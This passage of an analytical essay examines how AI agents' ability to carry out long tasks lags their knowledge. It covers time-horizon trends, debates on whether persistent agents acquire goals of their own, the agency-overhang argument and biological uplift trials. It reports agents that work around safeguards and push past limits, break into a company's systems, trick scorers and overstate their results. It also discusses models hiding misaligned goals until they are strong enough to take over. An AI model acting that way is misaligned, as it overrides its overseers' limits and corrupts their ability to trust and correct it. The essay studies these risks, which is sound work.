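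Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and the autumn, which suggests otherwise. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 3.6 over that period, doubling roughly every four months, which is close to METR's pace. Both findings could be right if agents' ability to complete longer tasks is improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

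### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Press accounts differ on this point, so "none" is less certain than the broader finding that the designs were weak. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

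*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about AI safety research more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The test kept 92 pairs on which researchers had expressed strong confidence, and a model had to pick the better proposal in each. Human researchers would agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have been barely better than guessing, but it was probably worse than the researchers.

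Both tests treat human opinion as the right answer, which favours people, because a model that prefers an unfashionable proposal might be right. This objection applies less to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, because it measured how well the models' ideas worked in practice. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method brought, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

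In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents as lacking creativity and judgement, and leaves open how quickly better training or scaffolds could supply them. Two questions are a very small sample, but the pattern matches Epoch AI's result. In both cases the agents could run the experiments but made mistakes in deciding what to try or what to conclude.

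### How much of the lag remains

For self-contained software tasks with a reliable test, most of agency's lag behind knowledge has gone. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours can probably do a task that takes a full working day about four times in five. In 2023, GPT-4 could seldom finish a programming task that takes a person an hour. Agents still fall short on reliability, since one that works without supervision may need to succeed at least 99 times out of 100.

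Agents doing research work inside AI companies are perhaps a year or more behind their benchmark results. Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own jobs is two to three hours, about what GPT-5 achieved on METR's tasks in August 2025, fifteen months earlier. If the two horizons keep growing at the same pace, agents should be able to do week-long jobs of this kind without help half the time in early 2028. Naam would expect that to take longer. Nobody has measured a horizon for running shops and cafés, but the losses at the Stockholm café suggest that agents are further behind there than in research.

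The weakness in judgement may be separate from the lag in agency. A model can choose the better of two research proposals in a single reply, without using tools, remembering a long record or repairing early mistakes. Models still do worse at this than researchers, so the weakness would remain even if agents never lost track of a task. It also makes longer horizons less useful in research, since an agent that can't tell good ideas from poor ones may spend a week pursuing a poor one.

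## Whether competence at long tasks brings goals with it

The classic warnings about AI that resists shutdown or hoards resources apply only to systems that pursue goals. The chatbots of 2023 didn't seem to pursue any, and some people took this as a reason to worry less. Nate Soares replied that the chatbots seemed to lack goals for the same reason they failed at long tasks, so we should expect both to change together. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and they pursue the targets people give them more persistently. There is less evidence that they have goals of their own, and most of it concerns agents that pursue a high score instead of the result people wanted.

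### Soares's argument

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), begins his essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) with the fact that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to foresee every obstacle to a long plan. An agent that abandons its target whenever something goes wrong will rarely reach it. To succeed, it has to understand each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target.

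Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings or what happens inside the system. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

By this definition, a system that can't keep returning to a target will fail at long tasks and will also seem to want nothing. Soares called these two observations "more-or-less the same fact", and thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI got good at long tasks without coming to want things more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits his description well, since it gave up on its vending business after one misunderstanding about a delivery.

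He accepted that wanting comes in degrees and that a chess program already has a little of it, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. One reader objected that the program does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. If it still counts as wanting to win, then we learn little about how a system behaves outside its game from knowing that it wants something. I think the argument survives this objection, but only for tasks like running a shop, where almost anything can interfere, and not for chess, where the program only faces obstacles that arise within the rules.

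Soares separately claimed, with what he called "even less argument", that the target an agent pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for. His one analogy was evolution, which selected people who left many descendants. But people came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, and eventually they invented birth control. Soares thought an AI's target was very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended. If an AI with an unintended target is also excellent at getting past obstacles, those obstacles would include anyone who tries to shut it down.

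Most of the danger depends on the claim that agents will end up with goals other than the ones they were trained for. Without it, the argument implies only that capable agents will stubbornly pursue something, which could be exactly what their users asked for. The analogy with evolution shows that selection can produce goals that differ from what it selected for, but not how often this happens. Developers can also give instructions and correct behaviour they dislike, which evolution couldn't do. But they can only correct what they notice, and a mismatch may stay hidden until circumstances change, as when human desires seemed well suited to leaving descendants until birth control became available.

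### The replies from Christiano and Kokotajlo

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, replied that a system can be very good at finding the action that would produce the most X without wanting X. One test is to ask the same system how to produce the most Y. If it plans just as well for Y, it has a general skill at predicting consequences, and whoever writes the prompt chooses the goal. An agent of this kind running a shop would pursue profit when told to, and would give away the stock just as diligently if its instructions changed.

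Christiano pointed out that the agents of 2023 already suggested ways around obstacles when people asked, so by Soares's definition they already wanted things. But arguments about AI risk need a stronger sense of wanting, in which an agent has goals that people can't control and can't detect by testing. Christiano accused Soares of switching between the two meanings. Long tasks may require wanting in the weak sense, but that alone wouldn't make an agent undermine its tests.

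Soares partly answered this in an earlier discussion, where he argued that a planner can't write out a complete plan in advance because it would have to cover every surprise. A biologist facing 20 experiments in a row, each with three possible results, would need a plan with about 3.5 billion branches, and some results would change which experiments were worth doing. Any workable plan must therefore include something that reasons as events unfold, and people need to make that part safe.

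Ryan Greenblatt didn't see why this changed anything, since people can ask the system for the next action each time something happens. He imagined an agent that works on an objective for six months while a person scores each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve the objective. This should teach the agent to take actions the reviewer will approve, without necessarily teaching it to want the result six months away. A company can similarly pursue long-term aims through employees who think only about this week's assignments. Greenblatt acknowledged that such an agent might perform worse than one trained on final results.

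He also gave two reasons to think that the agents of 2023 carried little risk from hidden goals. The agents pursued goals only because of prompts and scaffolds that people had written, and people could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. But he warned that these reasons would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Companies have since used a great deal of reinforcement learning to make agents better at long tasks, so his reasons apply less well to the agents of 2026.

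Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, answered that Christiano and Greenblatt were describing an agent whose wants people can see and control. He agreed that such an agent would be very safe, but said it would still want things. He thought even GPT-4 wanted things to some extent when run in a scaffold like AutoGPT. He considered it a separate question, to be argued afterwards, whether people will be able to read and control what later agents want. He thought the prospects would be good if developers could keep agents' reasoning readable and honest up to human-level AI and beyond.

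Kokotajlo is right that Soares's title claims only a correlation. But Christiano's complaint matters more, because a reader who accepts the correlation still knows very little about the danger until someone answers the question about control. Christiano also wanted predictions. He asked which task AI couldn't do until it wanted things, and suspected that Soares would still be writing such essays after AI had made research ten times faster. He wasn't impressed by Soares's example of a hard long task, writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, because an author can decide what will happen and then add the hints.

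### Three ways to avoid the danger

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed the essay and thought its main point was correct but not new. He compared an investor who complains that AI can't found and run a company by itself with someone worried about AI risk who is relieved that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals. He argued that both have made the same observation, so progress on the investor's problem makes the other person's worse. He denied that this made disaster inevitable and described three ways people might, at least in principle, avoid it.

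An agent could want to reach its goal and also want to be honest and helpful, as many people do, and the second desire could be strong enough to prevail when the two conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 is some evidence for this, since it ran its vending business more honestly but less profitably. However, Opus 5's later lapses suggest that developers can't assume the next model will have the same priorities.

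Alternatively, the agent's goal might never make betrayal look like a good idea to it, even in situations unlike those in its training. Byrnes thought the idea sound but doubted that the best-known method, which resembles Greenblatt's hourly reviews, would work in practice. Developers will also find this approach hard to test. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that safety methods will have to keep working when AI becomes strong enough to take over. An agent that knew when it would be strong enough could behave well until then.

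Finally, people could decline to build such agents, or keep a person involved in their decisions. Companies have done more to give up this option than any other. OpenAI's staff still step in during many longer research tasks, but agents finish a growing share of shorter ones without help.

### Whether later agents keep to their goals

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested how well agents keep to an assigned goal. In a stock-trading simulation, the researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then put them under pressure to do something else. Recent agents kept to the goal well. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had strayed, they often strayed too and failed to correct course.

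Soares would expect better agents to be steadier, and they were. But their goal came from the instructions, and a misleading record was often enough to replace it. That looks more like Christiano's system, which pursues whatever goal its text supplies, than like an agent with a fixed goal of its own. According to the paper, agents' inability to pursue goals steadily has so far limited the risks from deception and manipulation. If so, the lag in agency provided some protection that steadier agents remove.

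OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks kept pushing past limits at which earlier models had stopped. The same model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. This illustrates Byrnes's point well, because persistence was useful for the mathematics but also made the model harder to contain. OpenAI suspended internal access, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole, and then restored limited access.

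### A goal of its own, zeal or forgetting

The model's behaviour has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things. If it had a goal of its own, its unwanted actions should serve something other than the task, across many tasks. If it was too zealous, its unwanted actions should serve the task. If it forgot its instructions, it should break them more often as a run gets longer, and better memory should make this less frequent.

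Forgetting explains part of it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. In one case, though, the model wrote both in its reasoning and to its user that it was working around a safeguard, so it can't have forgotten the safeguard was there. Forgetting also doesn't explain persistence, because an agent that has lost track of a rule has no special reason to keep trying when something blocks it.

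Zeal for the user's task explains the unwanted actions better than a secret aim does. OpenAI describes them as being "in pursuit of the user's goal", and the agent announced what it was doing, which an agent with a secret aim would have had a reason to avoid. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes Anthropic's incidents as mostly involving "reckless" measures to finish difficult tasks that users had set. With the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored, and judged that these too served the user's task and not an independent goal. Both companies are assessing their own products, and a rate just below one in 10,000 could still mean hundreds of such actions among several million replies.

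In a more troubling version of the first explanation, the system's goal is a high score. Christiano had suggested this in his 2023 reply, where he thought that a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, whether or not its tasks are long. If a user asks for a working program, an agent that wants a passing score will usually do what the user wants. Their aims conflict when the task is impossible or when faking success is easier.

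This distinction mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who thought the agent had cheated at its task and had "not gone rogue". A later investigation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that tricking the scorer seemed to matter more to the agents than solving their tasks legitimately. That isn't quite the same as eagerness to achieve the user's goal, because the people running the test wanted to know what the agents could really do. But the test rewarded a passing score, so the incident doesn't clearly show whether the agents wanted scores or took their assignment too literally.

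In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that such incidents suggest the danger he had described is "not just a theoretical possibility". He now puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though his worry also rests on how quickly AI may speed up AI research. He has moved closer to Soares's level of concern, but through his own argument about reward. Soares's essay also allows for this, since a high score tends to accompany what developers want but isn't the same thing.

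The evidence for Soares's last step, in which the agent treats people as obstacles, is weaker. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Christiano's November lectures, the Hugging Face incident did not involve this step or any ambition to take over completely. 80,000 Hours also reports that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

That possibility makes better behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, and all the severe incidents of reckless behaviour it observed involved earlier versions, before some of the model's most effective training. Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, responded that Anthropic had superficially trained away the warning signs. Good conduct alone can't show who is right, because a system with the wrong goal may still appear helpful. *A Behavioural and Representational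 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that this can happen when helpfulness serves that goal. METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even if agents do want high scores, Shah doubts that this would lead them to seek power. He expects companies to run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most. He argues that we should naturally expect this to produce an agent that cheats to get a good score at the end of that period, and such an agent has little use for control of the world in ten years. He accepts that short-term cheating could turn into longer-term ambition, but doesn't think we should expect it by default. One reader of the interview noticed that OpenAI was soon describing models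 whose actions may unfold over weeks. This doesn't refute Shah, because a model can run for weeks without being trained on tasks of that length. But his argument gets weaker as companies train agents on longer tasks, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

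## Whether stored knowledge makes a gain in agency more dangerous

If models know a great deal before they can act on it, a later gain in agency lets them use knowledge they have accumulated over years. Some writers therefore expected the lag to make agents more dangerous when they arrived. The record since 2023 supports part of this argument. Agency arrived fast, but over years instead of weeks. People mostly expected too much of agents until 2026, when forecasters began to expect too little.

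### The agency overhang

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in spring 2023 in *The Agency Overhang*. He wrote that GPT-4 was already superhuman in several respects but had little ability to carry out a plan with many steps. That ability might come from a larger model, a new kind of training or a better scaffold, and he didn't think it mattered which. He expected a model that gained it to be much better at acquiring money and computers, manipulating large groups of people and improving itself.

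The argument has three premises:

- Knowledge and agency multiply each other's effects, so a gain in agency matters more in a model that knows more.
- The missing agency could arrive quickly.
- People would underestimate how quickly it could arrive.

Ladish only implied the point about multiplication, but he stated the other two outright. By "quickly" he meant anything from a sudden change during one training run to a development over weeks or months.

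Ladish also pointed out a weakness in safety testing. A company might test a model by itself and find it harmless, and then someone else might connect it to a powerful scaffold. A model that programs well might even write itself a better scaffold, which would take far less computing power than training a new model. People were already trying this with AutoGPT, though he didn't expect much from it while models were far worse programmers than people.

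According to a related argument from 2024, making chatbots better planners could help future AI agents more than it helps people, who already have human-level planning ability. Even safety research could have this effect if it improves chatbots' planning without also making agents safer. An agent that can consult a language model for forecasts and plans might skip a stage people used to expect, in which the first goal-seeking AI would be like a person with little influence and a poor understanding of the world. That stage would have given everyone some practice while the stakes were low. One possible conclusion is that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools.

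This argument treats the agent and the tool as separate systems, but companies built their agents out of the planning tools. As the argument predicts, those agents began with broad knowledge, but they were still weak at carrying out tasks. Claudius had all of its model's business advice and still sold metal cubes at a loss, so good plans are worth less to a poor agent than the argument assumes.

### A worked example

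Suppose a model completes a project only if it knows what to do (probability *k*) and then carries it out (probability *a*). Its chance of success is *k* × *a*. If *k* stays at 0.9 while *a* rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the chance of success goes from 0.9% to 45%, even though the model has learned no new facts.

If *k* were only 0.1, the same gain in agency would raise the chance from 0.1% to 5%. Success becomes fifty times as likely in both cases, but the chance rises by 44 percentage points for the more knowledgeable model and by about five for the less knowledgeable one.

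We can also compare a path on which knowledge comes first with one on which *k* and *a* rise together:

| Chance of carrying out the project (*a*) | Success if *k* is already 0.9 | Success if *k* equals *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 27% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 81% |

When *a* is 10%, the agent that got its knowledge first is nine times as likely to succeed as the agent whose abilities rose together. Their chances are equal by the time *a* reaches 90%, so the second agent must improve faster towards the end. As *a* rises from 50% to 90%, the second agent's chance of success rises by 56 percentage points and the first agent's by 36. Stored knowledge therefore makes agents dangerous at a lower level of agency, but it doesn't make every later gain more sudden.

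Multiplying *a* and *k* assumes that they don't affect each other. But a good agent can look things up and run experiments, so a gain in *a* will often raise *k*, and an agent that starts out knowing little may learn quickly.

The example also gives the model a single level of knowledge, but *k* varies widely between projects. It may be close to 0.9 for building a website and much lower for choosing a research idea, because models were still worse than researchers at that in 2026. The overhang consists mostly of things people already know and have written down.

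Finally, the example covers only one attempt. If a model with *k* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.01 can try 100 times, its chance of succeeding at least once is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 57%. A weak agent can therefore do harm where failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, as with fraudulent emails. Where the first failure alerts the victim, the chance of success is closer to the 0.9% for a single attempt.

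### Christiano's case for early agents

Ladish wanted researchers to keep their results on agents' abilities private. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for publishing more of them, partly because he was less worried about speeding up agents. He thought agents built from language models were "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems".

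He reasoned that a program like AutoGPT divides a job into steps that people can read, and at each step the model does roughly what a person would approve of. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a score that an AI might learn to cheat. Better scaffolds would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought less likely to deceive them.

Christiano also worried about agents staying weak because few people were working on them. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, the easy improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and a modest investment later could set off a sharp jump in what agents can do.

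He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it down by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would be gone, though he was open to any figure from zero to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those guesses, the half day gained later would exactly make up for the day lost in 2023. A later delay of 0.9 days would be worth 1.8 days of research in 2023, while no delay would leave the lost day uncompensated. He expected policymakers to benefit even more than researchers from extra time later on. Still, he called himself ambivalent and hesitated to recommend speeding up agents on purpose, since companies would look for these improvements anyway.

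Ladish wanted to stop training more powerful language models. Researchers would study the existing ones, experiment with agents built on GPT-3 until they understood them well, and only then move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the worked example, Ladish would have held *k* down while people learned about *a*, whereas Christiano was fairly relaxed about *a* rising early. Both thought the gap was dangerous, but companies adopted neither man's advice as a plan. They kept training stronger models while building agents as fast as they could.

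Christiano's safety argument has weakened since, because it applied to agents that people assemble from readable parts. He excluded systems that developers train as a whole to produce good results, and companies have since relied heavily on that kind of training. He had thought agents might become as useful as people "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking", meaning cheating to get a high score. The Hugging Face break-in, which looks like reward hacking, happened while agents were still well short of people at research and running a shop. His point about dry tinder still holds because it doesn't depend on agents being safe.

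### Gains made after training

A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the overhang part of a forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He used the word "unhobbling" for fixing "obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default". A person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind will usually fail, and early chatbots had much the same handicap until they could write out their working.

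The essay's chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* estimates how much unused ability GPT-4 had. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week contains 240,000 tokens of thought. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens before it became incoherent, which is equivalent to a few minutes of thought. If it could use hundreds of thousands, it would in effect have a week to think about a problem, even if each token were no cleverer. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it to do this.

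He was right that models would soon manage a week's work, at least in software, but he probably underestimated what it would take. In August 2025, Greenblatt observed that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing any very large jumps.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already tried to measure gains of this kind. For a model trained with computing *C* and then improved with a new tool or technique, they estimated *C*′, the training computing an unimproved model would need to do equally well on the same test. They called the ratio *C*′/*C* the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

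The extra training behind these gains typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1% of that would be $500,000, which a small company could afford.

The gains were also very uneven. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute on factual and mathematical questions. Toolformer barely improved at translation, although one of its tools was a translator. The LATS agent let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 on programming exercises, at about 80 times the usual running cost. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one.

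For many agents, no gain could be calculated. GPT-4, for example, could play Minecraft only with a scaffold, so there was no baseline score to compare against. The overhang argument is mainly about cases like this.

Because anyone might improve a model after its release, they suggested a safety buffer: applying protective measures before a model reaches the level known to be hazardous. If a company considers a 20% chance of completing some harmful project too dangerous, and thinks later tools could make success ten times as likely, it should apply them when its own tests show a 2% chance. This would also address Ladish's worry about testing models without a scaffold.

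The review found that such techniques often work only once a model is large enough. This partly supports the idea that knowledge and agency multiply, since the same scaffold helps a more capable model more. But inexpensive additions didn't close the gap in agency, as METR found when it improved its scaffold around GPT-4. Most of the later progress came with new models from a few large companies, so outsiders with a clever scaffold had less influence over when agency improved than Ladish feared.

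### How suddenly agency arrived

By METR's measure, agency grew continuously. The 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is roughly nine doublings in 44 months. No single release came close to producing that whole increase. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if large reinforcement learning runs worked well, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

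Continuous growth can still be fast. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that a horizon doubling every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)).

The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error is quite possible, because in its January update METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people,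 which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

A smooth trend can look sudden to someone who cares about one job. If every model's success rate fell with task length the way GPT-5's does, METR's formula would give GPT-4 a 0.6% chance of completing a 40-hour software task and GPT-5 a 9% chance. The best models of November 2026 have about a 50% chance. This is close to the worked example, in which *a* rose from 1% to 50%. Most of the increase came in the last 15 months. The two earlier figures are extrapolations, and the models also learned more over the period, so the rise isn't purely a gain in agency.

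Individual fields may have seen sharper jumps. Redwood Research describes a big jump in early 2026, when several models in a row exceeded expectations on software that is easy to check. Claude Opus 4.6 also had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, but the estimate was so uncertain that measurement error may explain part of the jump. Progress has been slower where success is hard to judge, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

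Agents could still make a larger jump by dividing up the work. Cotra argues that few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that an hour-long bug fix is, because the work usually splits into pieces that different people can do. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign pieces to others, which might let them make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Agents also can't yet do 80-hour tasks reliably.

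Aschenbrenner expected the use of agents to jump even if their ability grew smoothly. Companies have to rearrange their work to get much out of a half-capable agent, but they could give a fully capable one a job as they would a new employee. Many might therefore skip the intermediate models and adopt agents all at once. The models' knowledge would then come into use more suddenly than their abilities grew.

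### Whether people underestimated the change

People have underestimated AI before. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores for June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model had solved about 5% of the problems when the test came out. By mid-2022 the best model solved 50%, which Aschenbrenner notes was far above the top of the forecasters' range.

By contrast, people at first overestimated agents. AutoGPT's admirers expected far too much in 2023, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The AI Futures Project has since raised its estimate of actual progress to about 75% of the scenario's pace.

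AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using. He changed his forecast partly because he now thought horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

A bigger surprise came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had already sped up the company's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They also calculated that this speed-up put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although progress on most other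 measures had been slower than the scenario predicted.

These forecasters think about AI for a living and have often expected faster progress than other people, so their surprise is fairly good evidence for Ladish's premise. It is weaker evidence about agency in particular, because faster research may also reflect better knowledge and judgement. The new forecasts could also be an overreaction, since they rest mainly on METR's heavily redacted report, whose estimate of Anthropic's pace was very uncertain.

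## How people can supply the agency that a knowledgeable model lacks

A model that can't finish a long task alone can still help cause harm if a person supplies the goal and finishes the task. This kind of misuse is therefore possible before models become good agents. Most research on it concerns biology, where models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with questions and written plans, but only slightly, if at all, with practical laboratory work. In computer crime, where all the work happens on a screen, agents have already taken over much of what people used to do.

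### A person in place of the scaffold

Suppose someone with no training wants to repair a leaking dishwasher with help from a 2023 chatbot. The chatbot suggests checking the door seal. The person reports that the seal is fine and the water is coming from underneath. The chatbot then suggests looking for a loose hose, and they continue like this over a weekend until the leak stops. The person keeps the goal in mind, does the physical work, tracks what they have tried and notices when a repair hasn't worked. The chatbot only has to answer one short question at a time, which chatbots could already do well.

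People can make a model's knowledge useful years before the model can reliably act on it alone. The weakest agent in the earlier worked example knew what to do 90% of the time but succeeded in only 0.9% of its attempts. A person who can carry out half of the projects they have good instructions for would succeed 45% of the time using the same model's knowledge. That assumes the person understands the instructions and can tell when they are wrong.

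Carlsmith considered AI systems that combine advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power, but a person can supply the last two. An intelligence agency could choose targets, decide when to act and respond to setbacks, while a model that plans badly looks for weaknesses in software or writes propaganda. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the operation.

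A person and a model together can still meet Carlsmith's conditions, but it matters that the person supplies the agency. The police can arrest a person, and conspirators have to talk to each other and buy things, which leaves traces. One person can also direct only so many operations at once, though this limit weakens as models need less direction.

People can misuse any powerful technology, but language models are unusually broad, and copying one costs almost nothing. Because people can supply the agency a model lacks, a model can be dangerous before it has agency of its own. How dangerous it is depends on how much it adds to what a person could already do.

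### What uplift trials compare

Researchers call this addition uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes its most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. A proper trial measures uplift by randomly assigning people to two groups. Both can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. Asking the model dangerous questions doesn't measure uplift, because a search engine might have given the same answers. The graders shouldn't know which group each participant was in.

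Trials also differ in the tasks they involve. The easiest to run have people answer questions or write a plan. Trials of practical work are slower and more expensive, but they test whether people can carry out a task as well as describe it. Someone who can explain how to ice a wedding cake may still ice one badly.

### Plans on paper

The first two large studies came out in early 2024, and both tested written work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND had small teams plan a biological attack. Each member could work for up to 80 hours within seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts judged whether the biology and the operation would work. The study found no statistically detectable difference between the groups, and the experts rated every plan between "untenable" and "problematic",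 according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

The study had only 12 main teams and three additional ones, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Each person answered five research questions in a supervised session of up to five hours. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

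The two groups aren't comparable, because OpenAI had given the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The experts' larger gain therefore doesn't show that people need knowledge of their own to get the most from a model. Critics also disputed the statistics, mainly, Walsh (2024) reports, a correction that changed which results counted as significant. Walsh also thought that both studies risked overstating their results, because they tested access to information and not the ability to create a weapon.

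Models then improved quickly on tests of practical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, often with a picture of the result. In the hardest version, a model has to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The experts in SecureBio's study averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models. The scoring is harsh. An expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get a five-statement question entirely right only about 22% of the time.

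According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of experts on a test that asked each expert questions in their own specialty. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Still, companies could no longer argue that their models were safe because the models knew less than experts.

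A planning trial had more effect on what companies did. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group averaged about 25%, while people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a control score of 25% limits the gain any model could show to fourfold.

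Opus 4's users also made far fewer critical mistakes, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons, so as a precaution it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of biological information. It did not conclude that the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon. The Stack quotes its finding that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors."

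With such small groups, a few unusually able people could have shifted the averages a lot. But the gain was much larger than any found in the 2024 studies, and later models have helped experts too. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with Claude's help, compared with 0.37 using the internet alone. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

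### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no uplift from Claude, but the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

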